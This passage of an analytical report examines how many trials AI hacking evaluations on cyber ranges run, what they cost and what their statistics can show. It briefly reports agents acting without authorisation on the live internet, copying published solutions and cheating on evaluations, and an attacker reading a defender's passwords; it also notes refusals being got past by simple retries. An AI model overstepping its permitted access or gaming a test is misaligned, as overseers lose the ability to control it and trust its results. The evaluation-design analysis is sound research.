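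A slow model therefore needs more copies of the range to meet a deadline. Two copies of Zero Energy were enough for 12 median-length trials of GPT-6.2 Astra in four days. GPT-6 Astra's median solve took so long that each copy could fit only two trials in that time, so 12 trials would need six copies. Ghanem says short access periods were part of the reason AISI chose automated evaluations early on.

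Delays in the test network can also increase the token bill. Providers keep cached text for a limited time, often only a few minutes. If a network scan on an overloaded server takes longer than that, the model has to process the whole history again at the normal price. For Opus, a history of 100,000 tokens costs 5 cents to reread from the cache and 50 cents without it. If this happened after 100 of the 1,000 commands, it would add $45 to an $85 trial. That $45 is three times the cost of the shared Windows server, so renting a faster server could be cheaper.

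### People who watch and read

Staff time can cost more than either the model or the machines. Suppose a model writes a million tokens during a trial, or about 750,000 words. A person who reads 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read them all, which costs $5,000 at $100 an hour. Software can pick out the important passages, but even one hour of expert reading per trial costs more than the Opus tokens, and would add up to $40,000 over 400 trials.

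Monitoring trials in real time is another expense, and a recent incident made it harder to avoid. According to Crosley, AISI disclosed in August 2026 that agents had taken unauthorized action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of one hacking evaluation. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most evaluation work could resume, with real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. For about two months, the pause, rather than money or server space, limited how many of the riskiest trials AISI could run.

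Monitoring, like the machines, costs more the longer an attack lasts. If one analyst at $100 an hour watches ten trials, each trial costs an extra $10 an hour, about as much as the tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra. A second AI model could do much of the watching for less, because it would mainly read new text instead of rereading the whole history before every command. Reading 3 million new tokens once at the Opus price would cost $15 per trial. A person would still have to be on call to stop an agent when the monitor raised an alarm, including at night if the attack lasted 15 hours.

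## How many trials do published evaluations run, and what can they show?

Published evaluations usually run between three and twelve trials per model on each network or task. A single success proves that a model can take over a network. Ten trials per model can reveal a very large difference between two models, but they can't reliably distinguish a 30 percent success rate from one of 60 percent.

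### Published trial counts

In its comparison of open and closed models, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks and ten runs on a single range, The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks, but on the range it matched only the older Opus 4.5. AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks.

Most other teams run fewer trials. Liu and colleagues made three attempts per system on each of AgentCyberRange's networks. Al-Kaswan and colleagues also ran three trials. Happe and Cito ran six trials per model configuration on GOAD. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) used three platforms and often reported one run per condition.

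| Evaluation | Targets run as | Machines per target | Trials per model | Time or budget per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, narrow tasks | Containers | One or a few | 5 on each of 70 tasks | 2.5 million tokens |
| AISI, The Last Ones | VMs | About 20 | 10 | 100 million tokens |
| Liu and colleagues | Containers | 15 to 23 | 3 on each of 8 ranges, at each hint level | 81 to 111 minutes on average without hints |
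| Al-Kaswan and colleagues | VMs | 1 | 3 on each of 10 challenges | Up to 60 steps |
| Happe and Cito | Windows VMs | 5 | 6 | 2 hours |
| Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, Dante | Hosted commercial lab | 15 | Up to 10 | About 8 hours |
| Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, MHBench | VMs on OpenStack | 2 to 30 | 1 reported per condition | 1 hour |
| Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, CYBER RANGES | Commercial ranges | About 15 or 20 | 1 with each defender | 4 to 12 hours |

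The container-based tests in this table don't have the most repeats, as we would expect if slow machines that need a lot of memory were the main limit. The Last Ones has twice as many repeats per target as AISI's narrow tasks and three times as many as AgentCyberRange. Evaluators with many tasks seem to use their trials to cover more tasks rather than repeat each one, which isn't possible with a single range.

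### AgentCyberRange

In AgentCyberRange, the agent starts with the addresses of a few entry machines and tries to take over as much of the network as it can. To prove it controls a machine, it writes a marker file there. If the task requires administrator rights, the file must go in a folder only an administrator can write to. Software periodically checks each machine for the file. A trial ends after 500 steps or two hours, or earlier if the agent decides it has finished.

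Liu and colleagues tested each system at three hint levels. At the lowest, the agent received only the entry addresses. The middle level added a map of the network, and the highest also named specific weaknesses. With only the addresses, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gained control of 31.7 percent of the targets on average, and Claude Opus 4.7 came second with 15.0 percent. At the highest hint level, GPT-5.5 reached 46.3 percent.

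In one attack, GPT-5.5 broke into a reporting application, gained administrator rights through a local database, and found a website administrator's password in that database. It then built a tunnel into the second subnet, took over the website's server, and reached a machine in the third subnet, but it never found the password for the last service on the route.

In another range, agents took over a Confluence server, which hosts a company wiki, but failed to search the wiki properly. A proper search would have led them to the password for GitLab, where the company kept its source code. None of the six systems completed that route without hints. PentestGPT-V2, an agent designed for penetration testing, also failed.

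The same system often got very different results from one attempt to the next. In one attempt, GPT-5.5 attacked a vulnerable message server with a standard hacking tool and failed. In another, it wrote its own attack program and took over the machine. AgentCyberRange has a separate set of 110 web application weaknesses. GPT-5.5 found 31 of them across three attempts, but only 17 in more than one attempt.

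This spread changes the ranking of the models. Liu and colleagues report a single-attempt score as well as the average of three:

| Model, without hints | Single attempt | Average of three | Found in any of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 31.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.2% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 19.5% | 13.0% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.8% | 12.2% | 19.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 17.1% | 11.4% | 19.5% |
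| Kimi-2.6 | 12.2% | 5.7% | 12.2% |

If each model had made only one attempt, Opus 4.7 would have tied for fourth place instead of taking second. Kimi-2.6 scored 12.2 percent in the single attempt, so its other two must have averaged about 2 percent. GPT-5.5's lead is large enough that this variation would not remove it, but the order of the next four models could easily change if someone repeated the experiment.

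The hint results also look noisy. Four of the six systems did worse on average with a map of the network than without one. Opus 4.7 fell from 15.0 to 10.6 percent, while Qwen-3.7-Max barely changed. Most of these drops are more likely due to chance, though a map might occasionally mislead an agent.

The two-hour time limit may also have affected the scores. GLM-5.1's trials averaged 111 minutes, so many probably reached the limit. A slow connection to the model could therefore have lowered its score.

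Each system attacked each range nine times, three times at each of three hint levels. Liu and colleagues could have used the same 432 trials to make all nine attempts without hints. They chose to measure how much hints help, which made the score at each level less precise. They don't explain why they chose three attempts per level.

### Dynamic Cyber Ranges

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested how much an AI defender hinders an AI attacker. They argue that undefended ranges are becoming too easy for the best models. Their "dynamic" ranges add an agent that secures the machines, watches the logs and reacts to intrusions during the attack. In these comparisons, the attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, and the defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model that a company can run on its own hardware.

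The simplest comparisons used MHBench, which builds networks of virtual machines with OpenStack, a free cloud platform. Each attack lasted one hour. On a network of six machines, the attacker captured all six flags when there was no defender and four when an agent defended one of the two web servers. It captured none when every machine had its own defender or when one defender controlled all the machines.

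On a network of 30 machines, the attacker captured 20 flags when there was no defender. With a defender on a single machine, it captured 18 to 21, depending on where the defender was. It again captured none when agents defended the whole network, but those agents blocked so much traffic that every server became unreachable, which in a real company would have stopped the employees from working too.

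The other comparisons used two commercial ranges from CYBER RANGES, a company that runs exercises for governments and armed forces. On these ranges, the defender started 30 minutes before the attacker and had a full description of the network, including its passwords. The attacker had to discover this information itself.

The first range imitates a technology company with about 20 machines. With no defender, the attacker needed 4 hours and 11 minutes to take over 11 of the 13 machines it discovered. With Opus 4.6 defending, it took over six in 12 hours and 9 minutes. The defender had changed the company's passwords but left the default password on the monitoring system, which had recorded the commands that set the new ones. The attacker read a new administrator password in those records and used it to take over the domain.

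Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that the defender reduced the number of lost machines by 45 percent and tripled the time the attacker needed. However, they ran two sessions without a defender and used only the attacker's better session for the comparison. In the other, the attacker took over only six machines, the same number as when Opus 4.6 was defending, because some Windows workstations crashed. The crashes therefore lowered the count as much as the defender did. The longer attack time is better evidence of the defender's effect, but it also comes from a single defended run.

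The second range represents a healthcare provider and a government agency. Without a defender, the attacker took over both, but it needed about 48 hours over several sessions. With Opus 4.6 defending, it took over nothing in 6 hours and 53 minutes. The defender noticed the attack after 32 minutes and blocked it 16 minutes later. However, the attacker had only about a seventh as much time in this run as in the undefended one.

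The run with alias2-mini as the defender makes the result harder to interpret. It put its firewall rules on its own machine instead of the company's firewalls and watched the wrong part of the network, yet the attacker took over nothing in 4 hours and 39 minutes. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues credit the range's existing protections, such as strong passwords, but the attacker had overcome the same protections when there was no defender. Its failure against Opus 4.6 may therefore also have been partly bad luck. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that the variation between runs calls for statistical evaluation instead of single runs.

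### Trials lost to faults

Technical faults can leave a small sample with very few usable runs. Before adding defenders, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested their attacker on Dante, a network of 15 machines that the company Hack The Box hosts for human trainees. They ran Claude Opus 4.5 ten times as a single agent. Eight of the ten runs ended early with at most one of the 27 flags, because the connection to the lab dropped or one of the agent's tools froze. The best run captured eight flags.

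At that fault rate, an evaluator would have to start 50 trials to get ten valid ones. Renting the lab from Hack The Box saved Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues the work of building it, but customers can't inspect the machines or collect their logs, which makes faults harder to trace.

Some completed trials still don't count. A team of Opus 4.6 agents captured 19 flags on Dante, but it had looked up published solutions online, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues could confirm only 14 flags as its own work. In an early defended trial, the attacker and defender shared a computer, where the attacker found the defender's instructions, including the administrator passwords for the whole network. The researchers later put the two agents on separate machines.

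Refusals also remove trials. In AgentCyberRange, Opus 4.7 refused to continue for safety reasons in 12 trials, at least a sixth of its 72. Liu and colleagues excluded these trials, which makes sense for measuring what the model could do for someone who got around its safeguards. Someone who wants to know what the public version would do should count them as failures. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused narrow tasks, AISI instead repeated the attempt, and a few repeats were enough to get past the refusal.

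Leaving out faulty trials can also distort the success rate, because longer trials are more likely to hit a fault. Suppose a model succeeds in half its trials, always after five hours, and fails in the other half after 40 hours, when its token budget runs out. If a fault stops 1 percent of running trials each hour, the evaluator loses about 5 percent of the successes and 33 percent of the failures. The success rate among the remaining trials is then 59 percent instead of 50. An evaluator should therefore report how many trials were lost and how long each had run.

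### Three successes or six

AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones. The earlier version solved the range in 3 of 10 attempts, and the newer one in 6 of 10. With only 10 attempts each, this is weak evidence that the newer version is better at this range.

A 95 percent confidence interval is the range of true success rates that fit a result reasonably well. For 3 successes in 10 trials, it runs from about 7 to 65 percent. A model with a true rate of 65 percent would succeed three or fewer times in 10 trials only 2.5 percent of the time, and a model with a true rate of 7 percent would succeed three or more times about as rarely. For 6 successes in 10, the interval is about 26 to 88 percent.

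Fisher's exact test compares the two results. Together, the versions succeeded in nine of 20 trials. If both were equally good, chance alone would decide how those nine successes were split between the two groups of ten trials. A split at least as uneven as three and six would occur about 37 percent of the time, so p is about 0.37. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if p is below 0.05.

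The newer version may still be better. It also solved Cooling Tower, AISI's range with an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier version had never solved it. If the earlier version also had ten attempts there, a test combining both ranges gives a p of about 0.07, which is much stronger evidence than the results from The Last Ones alone.

GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that some critics have argued GPT-5.5 is as capable as Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview solved the same range in 6 of 10 attempts, but ten attempts per model are too few to settle the argument.

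Before an experiment, evaluators can calculate how many trials they need. A standard approximation is:

n = (1.96 × √(2q(1 − q)) + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)))² ÷ (b − a)²

- n is the number of trials for each model.
- a and b are the two true success rates, and q is their average.
- 1.96 sets the threshold for significance at 5 percent.
- 0.84 sets the statistical power at 80 percent.

| True success rates | Trials needed per model |
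|---|---|
| 30% and 60% | 42 |
| 30% and 40% | 356 |
| 93% and 97% | 465 |

Fisher's test is more conservative than this formula and requires nearly 50 trials per model for the first row. With ten trials per model, it would detect a difference between success rates of 30 and 60 percent only about 12 percent of the time. The chance of detection rises to 84 percent, still with ten trials each, if one model succeeds 10 percent of the time and the other 80 percent.

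The last row of the table matters for tests that have become too easy. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document that describes the model's safety tests. It reports a 93 percent single-attempt success rate on Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag tasks. An evaluator who wants to know whether the next model is better would do better to find harder tasks than to make hundreds more attempts.

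A fair test of a 30 percent success rate against a 60 percent one on a 20-machine Windows network would take 84 trials. With Opus and shared servers, each trial costs about $100 in tokens and machine time, so the total is about $8,400. With Mythos Preview, the total would be about $37,000. If ten copies of the range run at once and each attack lasts ten hours, the trials take about four days. A government institute can afford these costs, but four days could be all the time it has with an unreleased model.

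Ten trials per model are sometimes enough to show a difference between models. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model. It solved The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, while the two best closed models had solved it in 6 and 7 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The difference between 1 and 6 narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057), but the difference between 1 and 7 is significant (p = 0.02). Kimi K3 also completed fewer steps on average, 17 of 32 compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

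Kimi K3's one success proves that the model can take over a small, weakly defended network without human help. Running 50 more trials would measure how often it succeeds, but couldn't make that proof any stronger.

### Ten runs without a success

A model that fails all ten trials could still have a true success rate of 10 or 20 percent. If the success rate is s, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − s)¹⁰, which falls to 5 percent when s is about 26 percent. An evaluator can therefore rule out only rates above about 26 percent with 95 percent confidence.

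| Result | Success rates it rules out |
|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | Above 63% |
| 0 of 5 | Above 45% |
| 0 of 10 | Above 26% |
| 0 of 30 | Above 10% |
| 0 of 100 | Above 3% |

For 30 or more trials, dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer.

Criminals can also try more than once. If a model succeeds in 26 percent of attempts, ten attempts give a 95 percent chance of at least one success. With Opus, the tokens for ten full attempts would cost about $850. A real company might notice the first failed attempt and improve its defences, but an attacker could also try ten different companies. An evaluator who reports "no successes in ten runs" should therefore add that this is compatible with a one-in-four chance of success per attempt.

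The same calculation gives a lower bound when every trial succeeds. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its trials, so its true success rate on that range is probably at least 78 percent.

A long list of short tasks gives a clearer negative result. UK AISI / CAISI also tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent weaknesses in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the most capable models did so on 20 of 41 tasks on average. If the tasks were independent, chance would produce such a large difference less than once in a million experiments. But all 41 weaknesses are in the same program, so the results show little about how the models would do against other software.

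### More trials or more ranges

Repeating trials on one range, however many times, can't show how much a model's success depends on the choice of range. Ten runs on The Last Ones help to estimate how often a model solves that range, but another company network with the same number of machines could be much easier or harder for the same model.

Liu and colleagues' results suggest that differences between ranges can be large. In some of the eight ranges, the best agents took over nearly every machine on the attack route, but in others they never got past the entry point.

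A simple formula shows how trials and ranges contribute to the uncertainty:

E = √(V ÷ k + W ÷ (k × n))

- E is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured average and the true average over all ranges of this kind.
- V is the variance in success rates between ranges.
- W is the average variance between trials on the same range.
- k is the number of ranges, and n is the number of trials on each.

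With only one range, k is 1 and all of V remains, however large n is. The evaluator also can't estimate V, because that requires at least two ranges.

Suppose a model succeeds in half its trials on average, and its success rate varies between ranges with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Then V is 0.0625 and W is 0.1875.

| Design | Total trials | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 trials on 1 range | 10 | 28.5 points |
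| 80 trials on 1 range | 80 | 25.5 points |
| 3 trials on each of 8 ranges | 24 | 12.5 points |
| 10 trials on each of 8 ranges | 80 | 10.1 points |

Three trials on each of eight ranges give a far better estimate than 80 trials on one. This supports the design of AgentCyberRange, although its three attempts are too few to judge a model on any particular range. Five attempts per narrow task are likewise enough for AISI's overall average, because with 70 tasks, extra attempts at each one add little precision. The result for expert level, the hardest, is less certain because only eight of the 70 tasks are at that level.

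Variation between ranges matters less when two models attack the same ranges, since a hard range lowers both scores. It still matters somewhat, because models have different strengths. Cooling Tower shows another problem with relying on one range. The earlier version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the range's ordinary office network and never reached the industrial equipment, so, as AISI pointed out, its failure didn't show that it was bad at attacking industrial systems.

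Counting machines instead of ranges can make a sample look larger than it is. AgentCyberRange reports percentages of 41 targets across eight ranges, and GPT-5.5 compromised an average of 13 targets without hints. But an agent that fails at the entry machine can't reach the other machines in that range, so the uncertainty depends more on the number of ranges than on the number of targets.

### Reasons for small samples

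The published evidence only partly supports the idea that slow and expensive test networks keep samples small. The idea fits the work of Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues best. They lost eight of ten runs to faults on a hosted lab, and their attack on the second commercial range, when it was undefended, took about 48 hours in total. Repeating that attack ten times on one copy of the range would have taken 20 days.

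It doesn't explain AgentCyberRange, which runs in containers. If all six systems made ten attempts without hints on each of the eight ranges, there would be 480 trials. The server had enough memory to run one copy of every range at once, and at that rate the trials would take about four days. More attempts would have raised the token bill, but Liu and colleagues don't mention tokens or machines as a reason for stopping at three.

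Al-Kaswan and colleagues are among the few who explain why they did not run more trials. They cite cost and say that results varied little between runs in their pilot experiments. Testing their ten models on the ten challenges costs about $70 per set of runs. If a set means one attempt at each challenge by each model, ten repeats would have cost about $700, a small sum for most research projects. Reading the logs probably cost more, because people graded 60 of them twice to check the automatic grading, and each reading took up to an hour even after practice.

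Happe and Cito instead ran trials until two in a row produced no newly compromised accounts and no new leads, which happened after six trials. This is a sensible way to find out what kinds of attack an agent will try, but it doesn't give a precise average for the number of accounts compromised. When OpenAI's o1 planned the attack and GPT-4o carried it out, the agent compromised one to three accounts per trial, with an average of 1.8 (95 percent confidence interval about 0.8 to 2.9).

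The dates and times in the names of Happe and Cito's log files also cast doubt on whether rebuilding GOAD held them back. All six trials fit into a little over 27 hours, and two pairs began only about 2 hours and 10 minutes apart. Each trial lasted two hours, which left roughly ten minutes for the reset in those cases, but a complete build takes two to three hours. Happe and Cito must have restored a snapshot, used a second copy or left the network as it was.

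AISI's run counts suggest that long attacks reduce the number of repeats. On The Last Ones, it ran Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex 15 times each with budgets of up to 10 million tokens, but only five times each on the same network with up to 100 million. Ten more full runs of Opus 4.5 would have cost about $850 in tokens, plus about $150 if AISI had rented a shared Windows server. A government institute could afford that, so time seems more likely than money to have been the limit, though AISI doesn't give its reason.

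Access to the model can also limit testing. UK AISI / CAISI ran only some of their usual tests on Kimi K3 because of how the model was hosted, a limit that more servers for target machines would not have removed. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench and has a wider confidence interval than the estimates for the other models.

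## How often can the tests be repeated for new model versions?

An evaluator with one large server could test a new model version on two Windows ranges every month, and the server would still be idle for most of the year. It is harder to get access to every version and to keep a range unchanged long enough to compare new results with old ones.

### The Last Ones in 2026

AISI's tests on The Last Ones are the best-documented series. Between 13 April and 23 July 2026, AISI published five reports with results for six model versions. It published the last report with CAISI. Each version made ten attempts.

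| Published | Model version | Range solved |
|---|---|---|
| 13 April | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 |
| 30 April | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later given as 3 of 10 |
| 13 May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| 17 July | GLM-5.2 | 0 of 10 |
| 17 July | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0 of 10 |
| 23 July | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 |

UK AISI can report quickly. It tested Mythos Preview before release and published the results six days after Anthropic announced the model. UK AISI and CAISI published their report on Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot AI released the model, though they updated the report in August.

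The server in the density example, which holds two copies of a 20-machine Windows range, could run these 60 attempts well within the 101 days that the five reports span. If each attempt took ten hours, plus 15 minutes for setup and reset, all 60 would take 13 days.

AISI ran more tests than these. By July, four publicly released closed models had solved the range, one of them in 7 of 10 attempts, but the five reports do not give separate results for all four. AISI's *Incident Report* describes another July evaluation, which compared an existing range with a new one in 122 runs, twice as many as in the five reports combined. Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for 78 of the runs, and five other models averaged about nine each across the two ranges.

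The news site The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts in the 30 April test, but AISI gave three in ten on 13 May and did not explain the difference. AISI may have replaced a faulty attempt or run a new set of ten. Anyone comparing a later version of GPT-5.5 with the original needs to know which it did.

### Two checkpoints of one model

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training. After the April report, AISI received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which solved The Last Ones twice as often as the earlier one. Each checkpoint made only ten attempts, so this is weak evidence of a difference, but the newer one was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial range. AISI concluded that its estimate of the best models' abilities can change with later versions of one model, even without a new release.

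The Decoder reported that Anthropic also gave the newer checkpoint to its partners, so the earlier result understated the capability of the model some users had. Epoch AI thinks the two versions help explain why some people saw little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. On Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, while GPT-5.5 was only two or three months ahead.

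An evaluator who tests each named model once can easily miss a change like this. A model may also change between testing and release. AISI finished testing a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November, four days before OpenAI published the model's system card, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Evaluators in this position should ask the developer for an exact version identifier and repeat a few trials after the release.

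How often a test is worth repeating depends on how fast models improve. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks that the best models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, task length grows almost sixfold between yearly tests, by 56 percent between quarterly tests and by 16 percent between monthly tests. Ten trials on a range would rarely detect a change as small as 16 percent, so monthly tests are mainly useful for catching sudden jumps, such as those of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which both improved much faster than the trend.

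### A year of tests for one developer

The total attack hours in a testing programme are versions × ranges × runs per range × hours per run. Suppose a developer trains four models a year and shares three checkpoints of each. If an evaluator tests all 12 checkpoints on two Windows ranges, with ten runs of ten hours on each range, the attacks take 12 × 2 × 10 × 10 = 2,400 hours.

The table compares this with a container suite of 70 narrow tasks and five attempts at each, as in AISI's comparison of open and closed models. The assumptions are that an attempt lasts ten minutes and that setup and reset together take one minute for containers and 15 minutes for Windows VMs. Each container trial needs 2.32 gigabytes of memory for one target and one attack machine. Both programmes run on the server with 220 gigabytes available. The costs are based on the earlier prices for Claude Opus and rented machines.

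| | Container suite | Two Windows ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Trials per version | 350 | 20 |
| Trials in parallel | 94 | 2 |
| Time per version | 44 minutes | 4.3 days |
| Time for 12 versions | 8.8 hours | 51 days |
| Tokens for 12 versions | Up to $8,900 | $20,400 |
| Machine rental for 12 versions | $27 | $3,600 |

The Windows tests would keep the server busy for 14 percent of the year. An evaluator who needs results sooner could rent the bare-metal server from the cost example, which holds ten copies of the range, and finish testing each version in less than a day.

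The container suite would probably take longer than the table suggests, because 94 simultaneous attempts could use 23.5 million tokens a minute. With an allowance of 2 million a minute, the 350 attempts would need more than seven hours if they all used their full token budgets, but an evaluator could still test a new version overnight.

Server time becomes scarce when the evaluator adds developers, slower models or more runs. Testing five developers on the same schedule would take 256 days a year. Testing 12 versions as slow as GPT-6 Astra on one copy of Zero Energy, with 12 trials each, would take just as long. Distinguishing a 30 percent success rate from one of 60 percent requires roughly 42 runs per range. Doing that many instead of ten would occupy the server for 215 days for a single developer's versions and use about $86,000 of tokens.

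If an expert spent an hour reading the logs from each trial, at the earlier rate of $100 an hour, the 240 Windows trials would cost another $24,000, as much as the tokens and machines together.

Evaluators can save some of this work by stopping early. AISI has released optstop, a free tool that keeps running an evaluation where results are uncertain and stops it once estimates are precise or stable enough. An evaluator who only wants to know whether a model can solve a range can stop at the first success, which takes about three attempts on average if the model succeeds 30 percent of the time. But running a fixed, smaller number of attempts risks missing rare successes. If AISI had kept only a random five of Kimi K3's ten attempts, it would have had a 50 percent chance of missing the model's one success.

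### Keeping a rerun comparable

If a new version scores higher than the old one, the evaluator wants to know that the model improved and the network did not become easier. The safest way to keep the network the same is to save the finished disk of every machine and restore those disks for each test. An evaluator who rebuilds the network from a configuration file may get different software, because installers often download the latest version of a program unless the file names an exact one.

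Security updates are a common cause of such differences. An update can close a planned weakness and block the intended route through the range. Updates matter even more on a range like Zero Energy, where AISI planted no route and the agent has to find its own.

Leaving out updates keeps the machines the same but can make them easier to attack over time. Researchers keep finding flaws in old software, and a newer model may have learned about them from its training data. A frozen range therefore shows how much better models have become at attacking one network. To test models against a network like that of a company that installs its updates, an evaluator needs a second, current copy of the range and has to run the older models on it too.

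The attack machine has to stay the same too. A newer version of Kali Linux may include a ready-made attack that an earlier model had to write for itself. Internet access makes this hard to control because an agent can download new tools or find a published solution. AISI has tightened its limits on internet access since August 2026, and Thesis9 reports that the models had no internet access on Zero Energy. If AISI tests a new model on an older range under stricter limits, the limits may account for part of any change in the score.

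Instructions and safeguards also affect the result. Some of the 122 runs in July used a faulty task prompt, so evaluators could not fairly compare them with later runs that used the correct one. UK AISI / CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards of American closed models to measure the models' full ability. If evaluators left the safeguards on for the next version, it might refuse some steps and appear less capable.

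Correcting a test can make its old results obsolete, as with Zero Energy. According to Thesis9, a configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. In the next version, AISI plans to start some trials outside the network and others from a foothold inside it. AISI would then have to retest the two Astra models to compare them with future models. Running 12 trials per Astra model from each starting point would use about $14,300 of tokens and 1,392 hours of range time at the earlier medians, or 58 days on one copy of the range. Trials from outside the network would probably take longer than the earlier median.

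The list of tasks also has to match. AISI now has 96 narrow tasks but used only 70 of them to compare open and closed models, so that it could include older results. The number of attempts matters less for an average score. In the April report, models up to Claude 4 Opus had ten attempts at each of the easier tasks, while GPT-5 and later models had five. Having fewer attempts makes the newer averages less precise but doesn't bias them. The difference would, however, distort a count of tasks that a model solved at least once. A model with a 20 percent chance of success per attempt has an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, but only a 67 percent chance in five.

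### Old models and larger token budgets

When evaluators raise the token budget, they have to run the old models again, or they can't tell how much of a new model's higher score comes from the extra tokens. AISI found that raising the budget changes how fast the best models appear to improve, as well as their scores.

AISI has done this only in part. The April chart for The Last Ones includes nine models. AISI ran three of them ten times and four of them five times with 100 million tokens, and stopped the two oldest, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, at 10 million. Bringing all nine up to ten full runs would take another 40 runs, cost about $3,400 at the Opus price and occupy a range for 400 hours. That is affordable, but the oldest models would probably get stuck early and waste most of the extra tokens.

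Evaluators don't need new trials to see how a model performs with a smaller token budget. AISI records how many steps the agent has completed as it uses tokens, so an attempt with 100 million tokens also shows how far the agent got with its first 10 million. This works as long as the agent doesn't know its budget and adjust its plans to fit it. Evaluators who expect to compare models for several years should therefore start with the largest budget they can afford.

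Evaluators can also check whether a conclusion depends on the token budget. AISI repeated its comparison of open and closed models with 50 million tokens per task, 20 times the usual limit, and with all 96 tasks, and found that each open model still matched the same closed model as before.

### Loss of ranges and models

A range can become unusable even if nobody changes it on purpose. Free evaluation copies of Windows expire. Cloud providers regularly replace their standard Windows images and withdraw the old ones, so a script that requests the current image creates a different machine in June than in January. Evaluators can prevent this by saving their own copy of every image and installer they used. They should also start the range a few times a year to check that it still works.

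Evaluators usually can't keep a copy of a commercial platform, and its owner can change the machines or close the service. Hack The Box, for example, discontinued Battlegrounds, where players attacked and defended machines in live matches. Researchers who tested an AI agent there can still publish their old scores, but nobody can run a newer model under the same conditions.

Evaluators also can't test an old closed model on a new range or with a larger budget once its developer withdraws it, so they should run it on any new range while both are available. AISI points out that open-weight models don't have this problem, because their developers can't change or withdraw copies people have already downloaded.

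This makes an open-weight model useful for checking a range. Whenever evaluators have to rebuild the range, they could run GLM-5.2 on it ten times for about $460 in tokens at the July price. If the model's progress differed greatly from earlier runs, the network would be the likely cause. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of 32 on average, so the check covers only part of The Last Ones. Ten runs would also reveal only a large change.

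Some ranges work correctly but become too easy. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in every trial, so a better model could not get a higher success rate. It could still solve the range faster or with fewer tokens, much as GPT-6.2 Astra was faster and cheaper than GPT-6 Astra. Token use is the more reliable measure, because a slow server or connection to the model can lengthen an attack without any change in the model's ability.

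Shortcuts can also distort comparisons between model versions. In July, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. If a new model finds a shortcut that earlier models missed, its score goes up even if it is no better at hacking. The evaluator then has to close the shortcut, check the older logs for it, and rerun any earlier trials that used it.

Evaluators also depend on the developers' cooperation. On 25 September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the two companies might not let AISI test their new models. Anthropic had declined to submit one for the second time in a month. OpenAI did give AISI a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

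Evaluators may also have to stop testing for safety reasons. AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests in August 2026 after a safety incident and announced in October that it could resume most of its evaluation work. An evaluator that tests monthly would miss two checkpoints during a two-month pause, and could test them later only if the developer still provided access.

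## How do evaluators give up realism to get more trials?

Evaluators can test small tasks instead of whole networks, count partial successes, start attacks halfway through, replace the network with a simulation, or stop as soon as the answer is clear. Some shortcuts make a trial less like a real intrusion, while others only make the result less complete. Shortcuts reduce server time more reliably than total cost, because an agent can use just as many tokens against containers as against Windows machines.

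### Many small tasks and a few range trials

AISI tests most models on many small tasks and very few ranges. In the data that McFadyen and colleagues used, a model made five attempts at each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks and five attempts at one range, The Last Ones. The small tasks give a precise average over many kinds of weakness, and the range trials test whether the model can combine its skills into one long attack.

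The small tasks save construction time but not tokens. Zero Energy took five months to build, and at that rate a single team would need almost 30 years to build 71 ranges. The small tasks cost about $3,550 per model, while five full trials on The Last Ones with Claude Opus cost about $425.

Academic researchers usually run only the small tasks. The test set-ups in the survey by Happe and Cito had a median of 15.

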